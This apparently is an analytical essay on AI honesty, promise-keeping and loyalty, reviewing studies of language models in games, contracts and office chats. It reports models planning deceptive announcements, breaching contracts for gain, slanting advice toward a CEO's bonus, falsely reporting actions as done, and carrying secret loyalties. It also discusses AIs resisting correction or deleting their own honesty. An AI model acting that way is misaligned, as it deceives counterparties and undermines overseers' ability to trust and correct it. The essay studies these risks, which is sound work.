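His argument is strongest against an AI that takes its whole morality from one theory. A commitment to honesty is much narrower, and an AI whose only duty was not to lie would have no reason to object to people having children. But his point about future wrongs does apply to honesty. A developer who writes "make sure that you never lie" may get an AI that deceives people now to protect its honesty later.

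### Honesty as a trait

In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that developers should aim to give AI virtues such as integrity and kindness. He thinks that an AI trained to pursue outcomes would have a reason to gain power, that fixed rules are often too strict or too lax, and that an AI that simply obeyed its users would help some of them harm other people. To show how a virtue differs from a rule, he says that someone can follow a rule against lying and still mislead people, while a truly honest person takes steps to be understood correctly.

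An AI guided by a virtue can also consider circumstances that a simple rule ignores. For example, an instruction may be harmless when one AI receives it but dangerous when a million do. Ngo expects capable AI systems to know which situation they are in, and wants them to use that knowledge when applying their values. He also expects virtues to survive pressure well, because someone who judges by results can talk themselves into a white lie more easily than someone strongly committed to honesty. If so, a virtuous AI might resist attempts to retrain it for harmful purposes, but it might also resist its developer's attempts to correct it, which would be a serious problem if the developer had instilled the wrong virtues.

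The Gradient essay gives a theory of how such an agent would reason. It claims that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, and act by the standards of those practices rather than for the sake of final goals. Its main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. A mathematician therefore doesn't need to calculate how to maximise the total amount of good mathematics, because doing excellent mathematics is usually the best mathematical way to bring about more of it.

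Pursuing a goal without following the practice that normally serves it can go wrong. Scientists who cared only about spreading what they believed to be true, for example, might use propaganda, bribery and fraud. Because scientists mostly try to persuade each other with research, other people can find their mistakes. On this view, honesty works similarly. An AI that lied to increase honesty would be relying on its own idea of what honesty is, while making it harder for others to discover that the idea was wrong.

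The argument for virtue does not need a claim as strong as that rational people have no final goals. The essay accepts in a note that one can still describe such agents as maximising an odd-looking utility function. The rule it proposes is also a calculation, since it adds a capped score for an act's own honesty to a smaller one for the agent's future honesty. A fuller version adds a third score for everyone else's future honesty.

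Suppose the cap is 10 for the AI's own honesty, and 3 and 2 for the other two scores. The false breach report scores 0 for the AI's own honesty, so its total can't exceed 5, while a completely honest warning scores at least 10. The AI therefore sends the warning, even if the false report could prevent five million lies. But a slightly evasive message that scored 8 for the AI's own honesty could total 13 and beat the warning. An AI built this way would refuse to tell large lies but might tell small ones, which a strict rule would forbid.

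The approach also depends on honest acts leading to more honesty. This seems plausible among partners who meet often and can recognise honesty, but much less so among strangers who exploit anyone who tells them the truth.

### Vague words and wide discretion

Ngo thinks people agree more about which virtues a politician has than about whether the politician does good overall. Several readers replied that this agreement is mostly about words. One asked whom an AI should be kind to, what it would have a duty to, and whether honour includes the kind that leads to killings. The same reader admitted that every other approach also leaves a lot unsettled. Ngo suggests that different people could give different AI systems different virtues and see how they develop, which would leave the disagreement unresolved.

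Honesty is less vague than honour, but it still needs limits. Our purchasing AI may know that its firm would pay twice what the supplier is asking. The supplier may well be wrong about how much the firm would pay, but caring about being understood correctly surely doesn't oblige the AI to tell it. The developer would have to say which false beliefs the AI should correct, and would need something close to a rule to do so.

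Another reader objected that people can take virtues too far or reinterpret them to suit themselves. Courage can become recklessness, and humility self-abuse. Someone who wants to attack an enemy can decide that the enemy broke his word, so the attack is just. The reader thought that agents who judge by results have less reason to distort their picture of a situation, because doing so leads to worse results. The reader granted that an AI could avoid such reinterpretations, but doubted that the usual ways of building in virtues would easily prevent them. The Gradient's caps help with excess, since no amount of future honesty can make up for a serious lie now. But an AI that has persuaded itself that the false breach report is honest will still give it a high score, so the caps don't prevent reinterpretation.

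The same critic argued that if developers could reliably instil virtues, they could probably also instil concern for humanity directly, which would make virtues unnecessary. Someone replied that virtue seems easier to teach, since people can train dogs to be good but can't train them to maximise good consequences. The critic answered that people, at least, are born with much of what they need to become virtuous, while an AI isn't. Language models learn a great deal about virtue from human writing, but they could know what honesty requires without caring about it.

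Ngo accepts that the main disadvantage of virtues is the discretion they give an AI, which makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded. He replies that this will be increasingly true of AI systems anyway, so developers may as well plan for it. That is a weak reason to give up a check that still works. If the AI reports a breach and the platform's logs show none, a tester can see the mismatch and investigate whether the AI lied. Testers would find it much harder to check whether the AI tried hard enough to be understood.

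A developer could combine a trait with a rule by training the AI to care about being understood correctly and also forbidding it to state what it believes to be false. The rule would stop the AI from deciding that a false breach report served honesty, and the trait would stop it from misleading the operator with the truth about last year's breach. The AI would still be unable to lie to save someone's life.

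## When do loyalty and unconditional promises do harm?

If an AI never lies, a supplier will believe its promise to pay on Friday. The supplier will also believe its threat to buy elsewhere unless prices fall by a tenth, even though switching would lose the AI's firm money. The promise and the threat work the same way, because both change what the supplier does beforehand and both commit the AI to an act it would later gain by skipping.

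### Two agents that never back down

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
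| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If one driver has visibly committed to not swerving, the other can either swerve and get 1 or crash and get −9. The other driver swerves, and the committed driver gets 5. But if both have committed, they crash and get −9 each, although either could have got 1 by swerving at the last moment.

Suppose a share c of drivers always dare, everyone can recognise them, and the remaining drivers swerve for them and for each other. A driver who always dares expects a payoff of 5(1 − c) − 9c, or 5 − 14c. A driver who swerves expects 3(1 − c) + c, or 3 − 2c. Daring is therefore more profitable as long as fewer than one driver in six does it. At one in six, both kinds of driver average about 2.67, which is less than the 3 everyone would get if nobody committed. Promise-keepers don't harm each other in this way, because when two of them meet, they trade.

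Refusing to give in to any threat is no safer than making threats, as Parfit's example of the man with the coconut illustrates. But an agent can sometimes get others to cooperate by ruling out some of its own threats in advance, as Renou showed in work cited by *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025).

Language models already reason about threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time, so its early record would have badly misled an opponent.

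### Racing to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who choose entirely by consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. When two such agents play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit as early as possible. Here "early" means before learning much about the other's commitments, which needn't be early by the clock, because such an agent yields to any commitment it already knows about.

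Commitments can do harm when agents make them in a hurry, before they understand the situation. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Suppose the two AIs are dividing 90 hours of computer time. The first can use all 90 hours, the second can use only 45, and neither gets any unless they agree. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 45 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, here two thirds, so the first gets 60 hours and the second gets 30. If the first AI has committed to accept no less than 60 hours and the second no less than 45, they need 105 hours, which is more than there are. Neither meant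 to exploit the other, but they can't make a deal, and each is now bound to punish the other.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit first may affect AIs before they are clever enough to foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. People rarely ruin themselves over a threat, partly because they can't bind themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make herself do it. An AI that can rewrite its code might be able to make itself carry out such a threat.

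Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) gives some grounds for hope. In its model, incompatible demands destroy whatever the players were dividing in that period, but patient players can still end up with nearly the best possible result if they bargain repeatedly and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next. This is little comfort if the first conflict leaves no chance to bargain again.

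The race to commit first is mainly a problem for agents whose commitments derive from their goals. An AI that keeps promises for their own sake has no reason to rush to make them. An updateless agent is more exposed to the race because it adopts a policy for every situation, which is, as Kokotajlo puts it, like making a bunch of commitments all at once.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a way to make crashes less harmful without settling who should give way. They add an option for the second driver to concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second nothing. Without an agreement, the second driver would never concede, because swerving is always better. But before playing, the two drivers can bind themselves to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and let the slips determine what they do.

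If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "swerve", they split the 8 equally. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of five in twelve and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Whatever they would have done in the original game, each does at least as well under the agreement. Both have to sign it before either throws out the wheel. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent may promote cooperation more than commitments an agent can make alone.

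### Loyal to whom?

Whether loyalty is a good trait in an AI depends on whom the AI serves and how far it will go for them. Loyalty means favouring someone, whereas an AI can be honest with everyone. For example, a supplier benefits from the honesty of a buyer's purchasing AI but may well suffer from its loyalty to the buyer.

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has dealt with this problem for centuries. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that a human agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal, the person they represent, in everything connected with their relationship. The agent may not profit privately from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's property and secrets. But the agent only has to follow lawful instructions, and is expected to be honest with third parties too. For example, a purchasing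 agent may bargain hard for the principal but may not defraud the supplier.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, show why honesty and obedience aren't enough. A user asks an AI to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the AI's provider has a deal with that seller. The AI has followed the instruction and needn't have said anything false, yet a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai also want AI agents to disclose whom they act for, so that the other side can decide whether to do business with them.

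It is harder to say whom an AI agent should be loyal to. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the law treats human agency as a relationship between one principal and one agent, but the user and the companies that train, host and develop an AI agent all shape its behaviour. Kolt adds that AI agents built by profit-making companies aren't single-mindedly loyal to their users by default. Borrowing the legal vocabulary could make matters worse. *AI agent agency* warns that consumers may assume an AI is their legal agent and owes them duties it doesn't have.

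A reasonable division of loyalty would let the operator, the business that deploys the AI, narrow what the AI does for users but not secretly turn it against them. A shop's assistant could recommend only the shop's own products, as long as it said so. In Riedl and Desai's example, the AI could have told the user that it searches only partner sellers, and the user could have looked elsewhere.

Loyalty can also go to the wrong person within an organisation. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on how much of an investment to cut. A cut would reduce long-term value but raise current profit, which the chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended on. All the models were told to be objective, but some reported to the chief executive, some to the board and some to an outside auditor.

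When the company was about to miss the bonus target instead of just clearing it, models reporting to the chief executive raised the recommended cut by 8.1 per cent of the budget, and those reporting to the auditor raised it by 4.3 per cent. The difference is small and could be due to chance. Three of the eight models showed no significant increase when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up with four of the models gave clearer evidence. It kept the chief executive as supervisor and changed only who would receive the bonus. The cut rose by 12.2 per cent of the budget when the supervisor would receive it, and by 4.2 per cent when another executive would. Nobody had asked any of the models to look after the bonus, so a developer who wants a loyal AI should specify that it serves the company and not whoever it reports to.

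Third parties raise a different problem, because they may need help that the principal didn't ask for. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle with orders to save a particular victim, John. It could turn aside to help another victim, Sheila, but John would then die. One version of the agent turned aside because this improved its estimate of the overall result. A "dutiful" version helped others only when this didn't endanger its assigned task, so it left Sheila, fetched John and then picked up a third victim, Max. The dutiful agent would also leave Sheila behind if its task were to collect a parcel, unless its designer limited what loyalty can justify.

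Loyalty is most dangerous when it is secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes models that advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without the operators, auditors or users knowing. It reports that developers can already train such loyalties into models in ways that auditors can't detect from outputs alone. The qualities that make an honest commitment valuable, such as the ability to survive pressure, argument and attempts at retraining, all make a hidden loyalty worse. Disclosure also matters for ordinary loyalties, since a supplier who knows that an AI works for the buyer can take that into account.

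### The trouble with promises that nothing can cancel

Suppose an AI agrees to pay $10,000 for goods that cost the supplier $6,000 to make and are worth $14,000 to the buyer. If the supplier delivers and the AI pays, each side gains $4,000. But if the AI has promised to pay on Friday whatever happens, the supplier can send empty boxes and keep the full $10,000. The fraud is safe for the supplier because the AI reliably keeps its promises. A promise to pay only if the goods arrive removes the temptation, because the supplier then gains $4,000 by delivering and nothing otherwise.

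Conditional promises like this one protect an agent only against problems that someone anticipated. The condition about delivery doesn't cover cases where the supplier obtained the order by lying, or decides that it no longer wants the money. A defeasible commitment covers such cases with general grounds for release that apply to every promise. But someone has to judge whether a ground applies, and an AI that would benefit from being released is a poor judge of that.

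### Who can release an AI from its promise?

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models correctly apply the most familiar ground for not keeping a promise, which is being released from it. Each test took place in a simulated office chat. In one, Alice asks the shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises it will. Depending on the version, the request is later cancelled by Alice, a colleague she has asked to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Only Alice, someone she names or someone authorised by company policy can release the assistant, regardless of rank. If a colleague merely reports that Alice has cancelled, the assistant should ask her.

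The study includes 1,440 such episodes and reports results for six models on 1,080 of them. It counts wrongly dropping a promise and wrongly keeping one as separate errors, because an assistant can avoid the first by never dropping a promise and the second by always dropping it.

Smaller models often kept promises that no longer bound them. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise 69 per cent of the time after Alice herself had cancelled. The transcripts suggest that the model lost track, rather than stubbornly keeping its promise. It would reply that it understood and wouldn't book the room, and then book it a few messages later.

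Larger models rarely made that mistake, but with no policy in place, they usually dropped the promise when a colleague with no authority told them to. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89 per cent of cases and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 per cent, mostly without asking Alice. Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled, so the colleague's message explains only part of its 89 per cent.

Letting the smaller models reason before they answered made them behave more like the larger ones. Gemma-4-12B carried out 9 per cent of properly cancelled promises, down from 53 per cent. But the rate at which it dropped promises on the word of someone without authority, beyond ordinary forgetting, rose from 11 to 46 per cent. When a colleague said to go ahead after Alice had cancelled, five of the six models obeyed at least 67 per cent of the time, while gpt-6.1-sol obeyed 8 per cent of the time.

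A paragraph of policy saying who could cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from obeying people who had no authority to cancel, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled promises. A written record of promises, which the models updated themselves, cut Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled promises from 53 to 4 per cent, but without the policy the models recorded many invalid cancellations as valid. The policy and the record worked best together, with gpt-6-luna handling 83 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone. Keeping these promises had no downside for the models, so the results show how well they can tell when a promise binds them, not whether they would keep one to their own disadvantage.

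### Which grounds for release are safe?

A promise with a ground for release is still trustworthy if the AI can't bring about that ground, or decide that it applies, just because breaking the promise would be advantageous. The table applies this test to the promise to pay the supplier.

| Ground for release | Who decides whether it applies | Can the supplier still rely on the promise? |
| --- | --- | --- |
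| The supplier releases the AI | The supplier | Yes |
| The goods never arrived | Anyone who can check the delivery record | Yes |
| A court forbids the payment | The court | Yes |
| The supplier lied to get the order | The AI at first, then an outside reviewer | Mostly, if the AI holds the money until the review |
| The supplier would surely not mind | The AI | No |
| Paying no longer serves the buyer | The AI | No |

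The last ground makes keeping the promise depend on a calculation again. An AI that wants to keep the money can easily persuade itself that the supplier wouldn't mind. That is a more tempting ground, because it sounds considerate and is sometimes correct, but the AI could usually just ask. Wei and colleagues apply the same standard to second-hand reports of a cancellation.

The buyer may want to be able to cancel without the supplier's consent. This deceives nobody if the AI discloses it when making the promise, for example by saying that the finance director can cancel any order before shipment. The supplier can then charge more or refuse. If the AI disclosed this only after the goods had shipped, it would betray the supplier.

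Letting the recipient cancel a commitment also separates promises from threats, because a supplier will want to hold the AI to a promise to pay but will gladly release it from a promise to do harm. An AI that honours such releases therefore can't bind itself to carry out a threat against the supplier. However, it could promise its own firm that it will punish the supplier, and then only the firm could release it, so the AI needs a separate limit on what it will promise to do to other people. It also needs to disregard any release it got by threatening or misleading the supplier, or it could escape its debts by frightening the people it owed.

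## Do today's language models keep their word when it costs them?

Language models often misjudge who can release them from a promise, but in the office-chat experiment that showed this, they had nothing to gain by breaking one. Three other studies from 2026 put models in games where going back on their word could raise their score. The models were instructed to score as high as they could, and they stood to lose only points by keeping a promise. A fourth study looked at promises that a model had no way of keeping.

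### Announcing one thing and doing another

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six single-round games. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, although everyone would do better if all of them ordered the cheap one. The model read the rules, an action that it had "publicly announced", and the announcements of two to four other players, and then chose in private. On average, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

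The models hadn't promised anything, so this result doesn't mean that they break more than half their promises. Shi and colleagues chose each announcement and told the model that the announcement was its own. They defined the announcements as non-binding and never used the word "promise" in the instructions. They assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and they argue that a model that departs from an assigned commitment would probably depart from its own too. I'm not sure that follows, because a model could keep its own promises and still ignore an announcement it has no record of making.

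Some models seem to have ignored the announcements. Half of the assigned announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were for the cheap dish, so a model that always ordered the expensive one would depart from its announcement half the time. In the Public Goods game, players choose how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pool, and each does best by giving none. A model that always gave none would depart from its announcement five times in six. GPT-5 departed 50 per cent of the time in the first game and 83 per cent in the second, matching both rates. The study had no comparison group without announcements, so it can't show how much difference they made. They did affect Qwen3-30B, which followed every one of them in the Public Goods game, though a model that just copied the announced number would have done the same.

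Some broken announcements helped everyone. In one game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose the model has announced two fish and the others four each, which makes ten. If the model catches only one, it saves the lake, but the study still counts a broken announcement. When models could raise their own payoff by breaking an announcement without harming the group, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the gain would harm the group, they took it 38 per cent of the time. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the lower rate may not show that models held back to protect the group.

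Another model, GPT-5.1, then classified the reasoning given for 20,428 departures. Half of the explanations didn't mention the announcement, and 30 per cent acknowledged the change only in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". GPT-5.1 classed fewer than 5 per cent as using words such as "lie" or "betray", and 12 per cent as strategic reasoning, for example that nobody would see the choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that most departures came from pursuing the payoff without reflection, not from deliberate deception. But the researchers requested only brief reasoning, so a model that didn't mention the announcement may still have considered it.

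In a July follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 make their own announcements in the same six games, played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what the others had done and rated how much it trusted each of them.

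When all five players were the same model, about 79 per cent of departures matched a private plan to announce one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses heavily unless at least one player volunteers. It had planned fewer than 5 per cent of its departures there, and mostly changed its choice after making its announcement. The planning prompt had separate questions for what the model would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

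The models' honesty depended heavily on the game. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its announcement every time in the Diner's Dilemma and never in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Over all ten rounds, its departure rate ranged from 0 to 62 per cent across the six games, GPT-5.2's from 15 to 97 per cent, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 10 to 99 per cent. Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is weak evidence of commitment, because a player can only lose by making less effort than the others.

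Experience made Claude more honest in the Diner's Dilemma, but no more cooperative. It broke 100 per cent of its announcements in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second, mostly because it stopped announcing the cheap dish while still ordering the expensive one. Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so it broke 98 per cent of its announcements, but each player got about 3 instead of the 2 that the Claude players got. Most people would therefore prefer to play with Llama, but someone who has to act on an announcement, such as a supplier deciding whether to ship, would learn more from Claude's later ones.

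Models also differed in how far they relied on announcements. When a single Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it tended to order the cheap dish after they announced that they would, and they then ordered the expensive one. Llama averaged 0.02 a round and the Claude agents 2.62. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that don't commit anyone. But Llama broke nearly all its own announcements when it played with copies of itself, so it seems to have relied on other players' announcements without treating its own as binding. Llama came out ahead in another group, where two Llama agents averaged 4.38 and three GPT agents averaged 1.53.

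The paper warns against using its rates as estimates for deployed systems, since it covers only three models, six games and groups of five. The models also wrote their private plans on request, and these plans may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

### Breaking a contract

Contracts resemble promises much more closely than announcements in games do. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduced ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer buys meals from a caterer over eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even weeks. Ingredient prices can change and stock can spoil. Neither side can renegotiate, and nothing enforces the contract.

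ContractSim compares language models with three benchmark players:

- The **rational complier** gets the best result it can within the contract, on the assumption that its partner will comply too.
- The **rational exploiter** does whatever pays best against a complier. In practice it pays nothing or delivers nothing.
- The **rational conditional complier** keeps to the contract until it sees its partner break it, and then stops paying or delivering.

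The conditional complier resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who also cooperates only with those she expects to cooperate. Sajja and colleagues argue that its conduct is rational, partly by appealing to resolute choice. They reason that a supplier would refuse the contract if it expected to be exploited.

They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover small breaches. Suppose a supplier spends $6,000 on goods priced at $10,000 and foresees that the buyer will pay only $8,000. The supplier would still gain $2,000, and may prefer that to no deal. A resolute buyer could therefore plan from the start to underpay, while a buyer that keeps promises for their own sake could not.

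Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each carried out 180 ready-made contracts in each role. The table gives their results against conditional compliers. A customer's result is its unspent budget plus the value of the meals it received.

| Player | Customer broke the contract first | Customer's average result | Supplier broke the contract first | Supplier's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
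| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | $347 | 42% | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $356 | 16% | $41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | $366 | 29% | $55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | $344 | 3% | $49 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. It complied in 83 per cent of its turns, about the rate expected of a customer that makes five payments out of six. It finished only $22, or about 6 per cent, ahead of the conditional complier. The models were better at defending themselves. After a partner broke the contract, the models broke it too in at least 89 per cent of games, although Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on average as a supplier before it stopped delivering to customers who never paid.

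Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' reasoning and classed 94 per cent of the customers' first breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of the suppliers'. About two thirds of Gemini's breaches as a supplier were planning failures, such as not having enough ingredients. But the models still broke contracts at similar rates when the terms were easy to meet, so hard contracts don't explain the overall pattern.

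Sajja and colleagues had told each model to maximise its own payoff, and the models hadn't negotiated these contracts themselves. A model that withheld the last payment may therefore have been only following its instructions. To test this, the researchers tried adding a sentence to the prompt. In one version, they told the model to avoid being the first to violate the contract. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that a violation might lose it future contracts. These additions cut the rate at which models broke the contract first to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. With both in the prompt, customers' results fell towards those of the conditional complier, and suppliers' profits fell well below its profits.

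Neither addition shows that a model cares about keeping its word. A model could comply because the warning about future contracts gives it something to gain by complying, or because it was instructed to.

Without these additions, Claude Opus 5 committed no breach in about 70 per cent of its contracts as a customer. A customer that only maximised its payoff would withhold the last payment every time, because no delivery follows it. The model may have treated the contract as a reason to pay, or it may have missed the opportunity to withhold payment or assumed that someone was checking.

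The story around the contract also mattered. When the experimenters turned the caterer into an AI hosting company and multiplied every sum by 1,000, Claude broke the contract first in 57 per cent of games, up from 32 per cent, averaged over both roles and all three kinds of partner. The relative payoffs hadn't changed, so an agent that only calculated payoffs would have behaved the same way in both versions. This suggests that Claude wasn't only calculating, but a supplier still can't rely on a commitment that weakens when the product changes from pizza to computing.

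### Promises with no means of keeping them

A model can also break its word without being tempted to. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) describes promises of later action that nothing in an AI's tools or set-up can carry out. For example, a chatbot with no scheduling tool can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow", because it won't run again until the user next writes.

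The researchers sent 293 requests of this kind to four small models that anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 46 per cent of replies failed. Of all replies, 37 per cent contained an empty commitment and 9 per cent reported an action as done when it wasn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed only 4.4 per cent of the time. It mostly told users that it couldn't help or explained how they could get the result themselves.

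These rates are approximate. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies, including its own, and flagged more failures than human annotators did. Tang and colleagues put the small models' true rate at 31.5 per cent or more. They also wrote roughly half of the requests themselves, because such requests were very rare in the chat logs they searched.

They tried three remedies:

- **Telling the model what its set-up allows** cut failures from 46 to 25 per cent when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler.
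- **Adding instructions on when to use a tool and when to decline** cut failures by 41 percentage points without tools. With a scheduler, however, models refused 9 points more of the requests they could have met.
- **Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones** cut failures by 42 points without tools, and raised refusals by less than 1 point with a scheduler.

Even when the small models had a scheduler, they didn't use it for about 8 per cent of the promises that needed it. Rewriting the reply could remove such a promise but couldn't set the reminder.

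These failures make a model's motives harder to study, though they aren't evidence of what those motives are. A supplier who isn't paid on Friday can't tell whether the buyer's AI decided to keep the money or was never set to run that day. An experimenter has to rule out the second explanation before drawing conclusions about the first.

### How to tell the two kinds of commitment apart

We can test whether an AI keeps promises for their own sake by removing its other obvious reasons for paying a supplier and seeing whether it still pays. If it does, it might be paying because it cares about the supplier, or because it tends to do whatever it last said it would do. The table shows how to separate these possibilities. The AIs in it would all like to save money and differ only in what else influences their behavior.

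| Situation | Only saves money | Keeps promises | Cares about the supplier | Repeats its stated plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It promised to pay, and future orders depend on payment | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| It promised to pay, but there will be no more orders and nobody will find out | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The same, except that the supplier shipped by mistake and the AI promised nothing | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay |
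| It promised to pay and nobody will find out, but the supplier has released it | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |

None of the four studies covers all these situations. The April study lacks the third, a comparison with no announcement. ContractSim's warning about future contracts is close to the first situation, and its last payment is close to the second. The office-chat experiment covered release, and the small model that kept booking rooms after a valid cancellation behaved like the AI in the last column.

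Real agents are unlikely to fit one column exactly. A person with a conscience may still break a promise if the gain is large enough, so a single breach doesn't show that a commitment was purely instrumental. A more informative experiment would offer the AI increasing amounts of money to do something, once when it has promised not to and once when it hasn't, and record where it gives in each time. If it turns down up to $50 without a promise and up to $500 with one, the promise accounts for the $450 difference. When nobody will find out and there are no later dealings, an AI that keeps promises only as a means to saving money should give in at the same amount in both cases. The prompt shouldn't tell the AI to maximise its payoff, or the experiment will partly measure obedience.

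An updateless agent may also pay when nobody will find out, if it thinks the supplier shipped after correctly predicting that it would pay. To distinguish it from a promise-keeper, the experimenter could tell the agent that the supplier ships to every customer without assessing any of them. An updateless agent would then keep the money, while a promise-keeper would still pay.

The hardest condition to create is the AI's belief that nobody will find out, and an AI that suspects a test may pay even if its commitment is weak. If it takes the money when it believes it is unobserved, that is good evidence that its commitment is weak or absent, but paying is much weaker evidence that the commitment is real. An experimenter could run the same temptation in several versions, from an obvious exercise to one that looks like ordinary business. If the AI pays less often as the scenario becomes more convincing,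 it probably paid in some of the less convincing versions because it suspected a test.

The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol is the newest model in the four studies, but Tang and colleagues gave it no incentive to break a promise. The newest models that had such an incentive are the three in ContractSim, and developers have released others since.

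## Would an AI's commitments survive its own reflection?

A test shows how an AI behaves with its current values, but a capable AI may examine those values and be able to change them by editing its own code or building a successor. A commitment is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it even after examining it and gaining the power to change it. If an AI's honesty isn't reflectively stable, a supplier who deals with an honest AI in January may be dealing with a dishonest one in June, even though no developer has changed it.

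Honesty could wear away in several ways:

- The AI deletes its honesty because it gets in the way of other goals.
- The AI still calls itself honest but narrows what it counts as deception.
- The AI decides that honesty makes its preferences inconsistent, and tidies them up.
- The AI learns that its developer instilled honesty for other people's benefit, and stops respecting it.

### A button that deletes honesty

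Suppose our purchasing AI finds a button that would remove its commitment to honesty. Misleading suppliers would save the firm $50,000 a year. But if suppliers could tell that the AI had become dishonest, they would stop giving the firm credit, which would cost the firm $80,000. The table shows what three AIs would do.

| What moves the AI | If suppliers could tell | If nobody could tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
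| It only wants to save money | Leaves the button alone | Lies, with or without the button |
| It only wants to save money, but training has left it unable to lie | Leaves the button alone | Presses the button |
| It wants to save money and also wants to be honest | Leaves the button alone | Leaves the button alone |

The AI that can't lie presses the button because its restraint blocks only lies. Its developer could extend the restraint to the button, but the AI would still have a reason to look for another way around it, such as getting a second program to write its letters. The AI that wants to be honest doesn't press the button, because it foresees that it would then mislead people, and it doesn't want to.

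The AI keeps its honesty because it judges any change to its values by the values it already has. A paperclip-making AI would refuse to start wanting thumbtacks for the same reason. AI safety writers often use the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the everyday example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

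Gandhi's case is easier than the AI's, though, because he wants people not to die and the pill would lead to deaths. If the AI's honesty consisted only of refusing to lie at each moment, it could press a button that deletes its honesty without breaking its rule, because pressing a button isn't a lie. To have a reason not to press it, the AI must also care about being honest later. A promise to pay on Friday, by contrast, already covers Friday. An AI that deleted its promise-keeping on Wednesday would be arranging to break its word, just as if it had emptied the firm's bank account.

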